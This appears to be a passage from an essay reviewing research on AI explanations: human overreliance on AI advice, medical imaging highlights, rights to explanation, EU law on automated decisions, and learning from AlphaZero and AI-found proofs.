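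They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored without the AI in a pilot. Some people also saw the path to the suggested exit highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, the highlighted path reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. It did not detectably reduce overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. A path written out in words ("left, up, right…") was no better than no explanation, presumably because it took too much effort to follow. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance. In the most extreme version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion.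 Only 15 people saw that version, but the result suggests that people will reject an answer if they can easily see it is wrong.

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested explanations with parts missing, which were meant to make people think more. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. If they did so by making people think more, a more complete explanation wouldn't necessarily have been better.

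In these tasks, anyone can check the model's answer, for example by comparing a path through a maze with the walls. This often can't be done in diagnosis. A doctor can't, for instance, check a diagnosis of pneumonia by looking at a coloured patch on an X-ray.

### Highlights on medical images

Jabbour and colleagues tested such highlights in a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of breathing failure in written cases that included chest X-rays. Some of the AI advice was deliberately biased. For example, one model tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their approximate accuracy with AI was:

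| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 76% | 77% |
| Biased model | 62% | 64% |

The highlights undid at most a small part of the harm from the biased advice, and the difference of about two points between the biased conditions could easily be chance.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes a more encouraging experiment, reported by Senoner and colleagues in 2024. Radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with highlighted images than with the black box's output alone. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, as appropriate reliance requires.

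The two results may disagree because the tasks differ. A highlight on a possible lesion shows a radiologist where to look, and she can then judge whether a lesion is there. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians had to decide what caused a patient's breathing failure, and seeing which part of the image influenced the model helps much less with that. This account would fit the maze results, but nobody has tested it by giving the same doctors both tasks.

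The type of explanation may also matter. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* found that feature-based explanations did not improve people's decisions and increased their overreliance. Example-based explanations worked better and helped people and the model together outperform either one alone. People may find it easier to compare what they already know with a similar past case than with a list of scores.

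### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which makes them more persuasive. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which such explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Citing sources reduced overreliance, as did visible inconsistencies in the explanations of wrong answers. The paper also describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems or estimated numbers from images with one of three warnings or changes in presentation. All three reduced overreliance in at least some conditions but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, probably because people also rejected more right answers.

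*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), an experiment, found that explanations in ordinary language slightly raised the rate of appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke the recommendation into parts. But the explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. In one comparison, people overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

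If a model is usually right, explanations can therefore raise the rate of appropriate reliance just by making people follow it more often. Following the model more often improves results now, but would do harm if the model became less accurate. Researchers need to report the two rates separately, as Schemmer and colleagues did, to see whether people have become better at judging advice or only more trusting.

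*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on it more, while people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. These are correlations, and people who already distrusted the system may have preferred to look at the evidence. But they are consistent with the result for cited sources, which also give people something to check besides the model's explanation.

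### Bad explanations, or no use for understanding?

Buijsman acknowledges that most experiments with feature attributions and counterfactuals have found little or no improvement in people's decisions, but he blames the explanations. In several of these experiments, people who saw explanations were no better at predicting what the model would do on new cases than people who didn't. They probably hadn't understood the model, so he thinks the results are little evidence about whether understanding a model would improve people's decisions.

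This is plausible, given how often attributions disagree with each other and how little some of them depend on the model. But it can excuse any failure, because whenever an explanation doesn't help, someone can say that it didn't provide real understanding. To avoid this, researchers have to measure understanding separately from its effect on decisions.

A 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin may already be a problem for Buijsman. He lists it among studies that found little or no improvement in reliance and performance. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite it as evidence that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. If both descriptions hold for the same people and explanations, people understood the model better without getting much better at deciding when to rely on it.

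A stronger test would use a readable model. Researchers could teach one group the model's rule until the group could predict, say, 95% of its outputs on new cases. A second group would spend the same time comparing the model's past answers with the correct ones. If the first group were no better at overruling the model's mistakes, this would count heavily against Buijsman's view. If the first group were better, this would support his view, especially if the advantage lasted once the model was given unfamiliar cases.

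People who can predict a model's output may still not know when it is wrong. Suppose a model labels a review fake if it contains many superlatives. Someone who knows this rule can predict the model's answers perfectly, but can correct them only if they also know when genuine guests write that way. People in the hotel experiment were right only about 55% of the time on their own, so they had little knowledge they could use to correct the model. A doctor who sees that a model treats asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia knows enough to object. Understanding a model probably helps mostly when people also have relevant knowledge that the model lacks.

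The positive results don't test Buijsman's view very directly either. He cites the maze experiments as evidence that well-designed explanations help, but Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated both the AI and its explanations, so there was no model for anyone to understand. The highlighted path helped because people could use it to check the answer. It would have helped just as much if a program had guessed an exit and drawn the path afterwards, so an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to the model for this purpose. The best evidence so far therefore supports giving people answers they can check, which is a good reason to want some explanations but a weaker reason to want models that people understand.

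### Can a less accurate tool be better for patients?

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) claim in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a less accurate tool that doctors can interpret may sometimes be better for patients than a more accurate black box. Their reasoning resembles Buijsman's. Patients benefit only if doctors use a tool well, and people are more likely to reject advice from an algorithm they find opaque, even when following the advice would give better results. They also argue that a blanket preference for accuracy may itself be a "lethal prejudice", the charge London makes against preferring interpretability.

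Suppose, as before, that a black box finds 95 of every 100 tumours, a readable model finds 90, and doctors alone find 80. If doctors follow the readable model for 90% of patients and use their own judgement for the rest, they find 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89 tumours. If they follow the black box for only half of their patients, they find 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80 = 87.5, which is fewer than with the less accurate model. They find more with the black box if they follow it for more than 60% of patients.

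So the claim could be true of a particular tool, depending on how doctors behave. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard offer no patient outcomes to show that it has happened. The calculation also assumes that doctors ignore the black box at random, but they might ignore it mostly when it is wrong. In the MASAI trial, radiologists using an opaque system found more cancers than those without it. Bell and colleagues also found that people may understand a black box as well as a supposedly readable model, so doctors may not trust a model just because it looks simple to its developers.

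According to the same paper, developers may have reason to build interpretable tools even if doctors' preference for them is a prejudice, because an unused tool helps nobody. This seems right in the short term. In the longer term, a hospital could also try to change the preference, for instance by showing doctors how often the black box was right when they overruled it.

### Giving the model a different role

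Buijsman doesn't think hospitals have to stop using opaque models. He concedes that if an opaque model leads to better results, even though people have difficulty relying on it, his argument from results is no reason to replace it with a less accurate one. MASAI appears to be such a case. But he thinks such results will be hard to achieve when people have to either follow the model's answer or actively disagree with it. He would rather give the model a role in which a person can explain the final decision without referring to the model.

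One of his examples is a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the doctor's uncertainty, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results that she understands. Another is a Swedish breast screening study in which one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, so the AI couldn't influence the radiologist's reading. A woman went on to further tests if either flagged her scan. This saved work and found more cancers. In his third example, a health insurer lets a model approve claims automatically if they score high enough. Employees judge the rest without AI assistance, so a person can give reasons for every rejection.

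These arrangements avoid much of the problem of reliance. Like London and Krishnan, Buijsman accepts reliability as sufficient justification for the automatic approvals, but unlike them, he wants people to make the decisions that others may need to challenge, such as rejecting a claim.

The separation is not always as clear as he suggests. An employee at the insurer knows that the model has not approved any of the claims on her desk, and may read them more suspiciously. In the screening study, if only the AI flagged a scan, no radiologist could say what looked wrong on it, although doctors could explain the diagnosis after further tests. The sepsis system also influences which evidence the doctor sees. If it doesn't suggest the test that would have revealed the infection, she can still explain her diagnosis entirely from the tests she ran, but her explanation will leave out the reason the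 diagnosis was wrong.

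## What is left to explain when a model is accurate?

Buijsman's argument depends on people misusing models or being unable to correct the models' mistakes, so the claim that accuracy is enough is strongest when a model makes none. Suppose everyone the bank's network approves repays the loan, and everyone it rejects would have defaulted.

A rejected loan applicant might ask how the network predicted that she would default, which is a question about the model. She might also ask why she would default and why the bank should refuse her a loan for that reason, which are questions about her finances and the bank's policy. An economist who had never seen the network might answer those two questions better than someone who understood every weight in it. If the network predicts defaults from patterns in card spending, the applicant could learn exactly which payments counted against her and still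 not know what to change.

She also can't check whether the network is as accurate as the bank believes. The bank can count how many approved applicants repay, but it never finds out whether the rejected ones would have repaid, because it didn't lend to them.

### Reasons for the person affected

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom officials arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. The trial would have been unfair even if K. had been guilty, because he couldn't have obeyed a rule that nobody had told him about. K. lacks what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, which includes being able to put one's interests to the people who make the rules, adjust one's behaviour to those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

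This interest supports a right to explanation only if it is important and under threat, explanations protect it better than the alternatives, and providing them is not too burdensome. Vredenburgh thinks the interest is important wherever people can't realistically avoid an institution that has power over them, such as a court or a welfare office.

If a lending model were perfectly accurate, a rejected applicant would not need an explanation to correct a mistaken prediction, but she would still want one to learn how to qualify next year. She might also want a say in whether the decision should depend only on the risk of default.

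Most of what Vredenburgh wants explained lies outside the model. To plan ahead, people need to know the rules and what generally causes the outcome the rules reward, for example that people who reduce their debts are more likely to repay a new loan. To contest a decision, they need to know the relevant rule and the main reasons for it.

Advice to address the causes of default may not help an applicant get approved if the network relies on something else. Suppose it has learned that people who shop online at three in the morning often default. An applicant who pays off her debts but still shops at that hour has become a better borrower, yet her score stays the same. The network is now wrong about her, although it was right about everyone in last year's data. If it stayed accurate for people who followed the advice, the advice would also help them get approved, however the network computed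 its answer. But a test on past applicants can't establish that the network will stay accurate for people who change their behavior in this way.

Vredenburgh also considers whether evidence of unfairness could replace explanations. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it, so Vredenburgh thinks they also need to hear why the employer considers the test relevant. They would need this even if the test predicted job performance perfectly, because it might do so by picking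 out people with an illness.

The most serious objection is the cost of giving useful explanations. A simple explanation may be too vague to use, while tailoring one to each person takes a lot of work. Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers should describe their rules in general terms and pay for experts who help people use the description free of charge, much as caseworkers help people deal with a welfare office.

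Her example is an Australian system for finding people who had been overpaid benefits. It estimated their fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The system would calculate an income of $1,000 for every fortnight and bill them for some of the benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own case.

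That rule fits in one sentence, but a neural network may not have a rule that short. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may be explainable only through abstract and slightly inaccurate rules. Her right to explanation rules out such a system if it distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, and people have no opportunity to learn how to comply. She is more lenient about systems that distribute benefits. Accuracy matters in her argument because banning all complex systems would exclude accurate ones that help distribute benefits and burdens fairly.

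### Reasons for the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, asks what people use power for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to use it. A company whose software scores defendants for dozens of courts has such power. It can influence more bail decisions than any judge, for instance by choosing one definition of fairness over another. The model's accuracy is mostly relevant to what the power achieves. It doesn't show that the company followed proper procedures or that anyone authorised it to make these choices.

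Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 special litter constables at random, notifies only the people it picked and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter. Lazar thinks the constable has no authority over you, because you have no way to establish that the town appointed them. The selection itself worked correctly, so a more accurate computer wouldn't help.

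He derives a *publicity requirement* from cases like this. Any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to determine that the powerful are acting legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful therefore owe an explanation mainly to the public, and only partly to the rejected applicant. The public needs to know, among other things, which rules the system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, how easily its decisions could have been different, and who is responsible for the system. The powerful don't have to explain every decision or the technical workings of a complex model.

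Most of these questions remain even if the model is never wrong, but the question of how easily decisions could have been different mostly goes away. Two models that are each right about 980 of 1,000 applicants can disagree about as many as 40 people, so an engineer who picks one arbitrarily may be deciding what happens to those 40. If both models were right about everyone, they would never disagree.

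*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that, whatever a system's measured accuracy, people can't recognise its authority as rightful unless they can see its governing logic in terms they understand. The paper doesn't call for a mechanical account of every output either.

One could object that power can be legitimate without anyone being able to tell, just as a company's accounts can be correct before an auditor sees them. Lazar replies that being equals depends partly on how people understand their relationship, so people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals are not equals. That seems too strong, but he could rely instead on the weaker point that people who can't tell whether officials are abusing their power can't do much to stop it.

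### Publishing goals and error rates instead

If neither argument requires an account of the model's inner workings, then perhaps its owner need only publish some facts about it. Buijsman discusses such proposals from Loi and colleagues and from his own earlier work. The owner would publish the system's goals, how developers translated them into something the model optimises, how well it performs, its biases, and how well human oversight and appeals work. Citizens could then object to a system that serves a bad goal or fails one group too often.

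This would give Lazar much of what he wants, since he is mainly concerned with whole systems. But as Buijsman points out, a system can be acceptable overall and still get one person's case wrong, and facts about the whole system don't help that person much to contest the decision.

He also considers Henin and Le Métayer's proposal to let people suggest a different decision rule and have it tested against the system's own. He thinks this is hard to do with an opaque model because nobody knows exactly where its boundaries are. Even if the alternative rule gives the applicant her loan, it is unclear what was wrong with the old one.

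If every prediction is right, the published facts cover more of what people are owed. Most of what they leave out is advice about how to get a different result, and the bank can provide some of that by changing the applicant's data and running the network again. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that a *general* right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations sometimes serve important functions. Their argument seems compatible with a narrower right for decisions that people may have good reason to contest.

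### Who gets the liver?

Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, answer London's case for accuracy in medicine by looking at how scarce resources, such as livers for transplant, are allocated. They agree that accuracy matters most if justice is only about outcomes, because better predictions help doctors get more benefit from each organ. But they think fair procedures also require accountability, transparency and the avoidance of bias, and that an opaque system threatens all three.

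London's comparison with aspirin seems weaker here because a liver given to one patient can't go to anyone else, whereas giving one patient aspirin doesn't take it away from another.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that Anna would live six years with a new liver and five without it, while Ben would live five years with one and six months without it. Anna gets the liver if it goes to whoever would live longest after the transplant, but Ben gets it if it goes to whoever gains the most time. Even with correct predictions, people have to choose which rule to use. The hospital owes Ben an explanation of the rule they chose, and it can give him one even if the model is a black box.

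Accurate predictions may still need explaining. Perhaps Ben would survive for less time than Anna after a transplant because he is poor and lives far from a hospital. The prediction would then be accurate because of an injustice, and allocating transplants by predicted survival would disadvantage him again. To object, he has to know why his predicted survival is shorter. Research on transplant patients might show this without anyone examining how the model works. But if the model uses hundreds of inputs, a doctor may not know which research applies to Ben.

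### What European law requires

In the European Union, some of these reasons are already backed by legal rights. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes the controversy over whether the regulation contained a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

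The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The information it gave her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

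According to the Court, the firm has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, clearly enough for her to understand which data it used and to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm has to give this explanation even if the system is complex. The Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data about CK would have changed the result.

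An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the firm to disclose the formula, the value it gave each factor for CK, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify the explanation. The judgment instead gives priority to an explanation she can understand. Where trade secrets or other people's data are involved, the firm must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. A country can't exclude trade secrets from the right in advance.

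A bank could probably meet much of this standard with a black box. It only has to rerun the network with different inputs to find, for example, that the network would have approved the applicant with £2,000 less debt. But the explanation has to be true of the network. A plausible feature attribution that didn't match what the network computed would not describe the principles actually applied.

A firm with a highly accurate system would still have to explain its decisions, because the judgment contains no exception for systems that are usually right. The explanation is meant to let people express their view and contest the decision. A good record might then help the firm defend the decision if someone contests it.

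The GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using a model's output. It applies to most of the uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education and access to essential services. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can require the organisation that used the system, rather than its developer, to give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

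This right concerns the decision more than the model. An employer might have to tell a rejected applicant that software ranked the applicants, that a manager interviewed only the top ten, and that she was rejected for lack of experience. It is less clear whether the employer must also explain why the software ranked her eleventh. Article 86 has no exception for accurate systems either, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

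Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that amendments published that July postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so people may find it hard to use the right before December 2027.

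### Learning from a better chess player

People may want to know why a chess move was good so that they can play better themselves, even though nobody needs to justify the move to the person who lost. Gambhir and colleagues use "explainability" in a similar sense in physics, where researchers try to connect what they find in a model to existing knowledge.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find out whether the network contained chess knowledge that people could learn. They compared the line of play AlphaZero's search selected with lines it had explored and rejected, and looked for patterns in the network's activations that distinguished them, treating each pattern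 as a candidate concept.

Most patterns in a network are useless for teaching, so the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that seemed to go beyond what appears in human games. They gave four top grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves on their own, then studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and finally tried new positions.

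All four players did better after studying AlphaZero's choices. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions.

In this study, researchers used AlphaZero's activations to help choose examples that taught grandmasters something about the game. The grandmasters didn't have to learn how AlphaZero computes its moves. Players can also learn from a program's published games, without access to its activations. To find out how much the activations helped, researchers could give a second group of grandmasters the same amount of time with AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen some other way.

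### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics is the clearest case where a correct answer still needs explaining. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. If it does, an accepted proof is correct even if the AI model that wrote it is usually wrong, because the checker examines each proof separately.

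A counterexample can be even easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. For this map it is

1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1

everywhere. The map also has a polynomial inverse, which sends (u, v) back to (u − v², v). The conjecture was that there is always a polynomial inverse if the determinant is a constant other than zero.

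By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Verifying a counterexample only requires computing the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

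Nobody needed a long explanation to believe the result, but Tao wrote about it anyway. Checking the determinant doesn't show why such a map exists or how anyone might have thought of it. Mathematicians who understand both may be able to find other examples or use the same idea on a different problem.

The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to show this kind of understanding. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so each submission to the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI, so they don't have to find the ideas themselves. A well-rehearsed author might get through a video without understanding much, but that is harder than submitting a text written by a model.

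An author can explain a proof perfectly without knowing how the model found it. That explanation wouldn't help anyone predict whether the model will solve the next problem or make a subtle mistake. This is tolerable in mathematics because people can check the next proof too, but a hospital has no such check for a prediction that a patient will live another five years.
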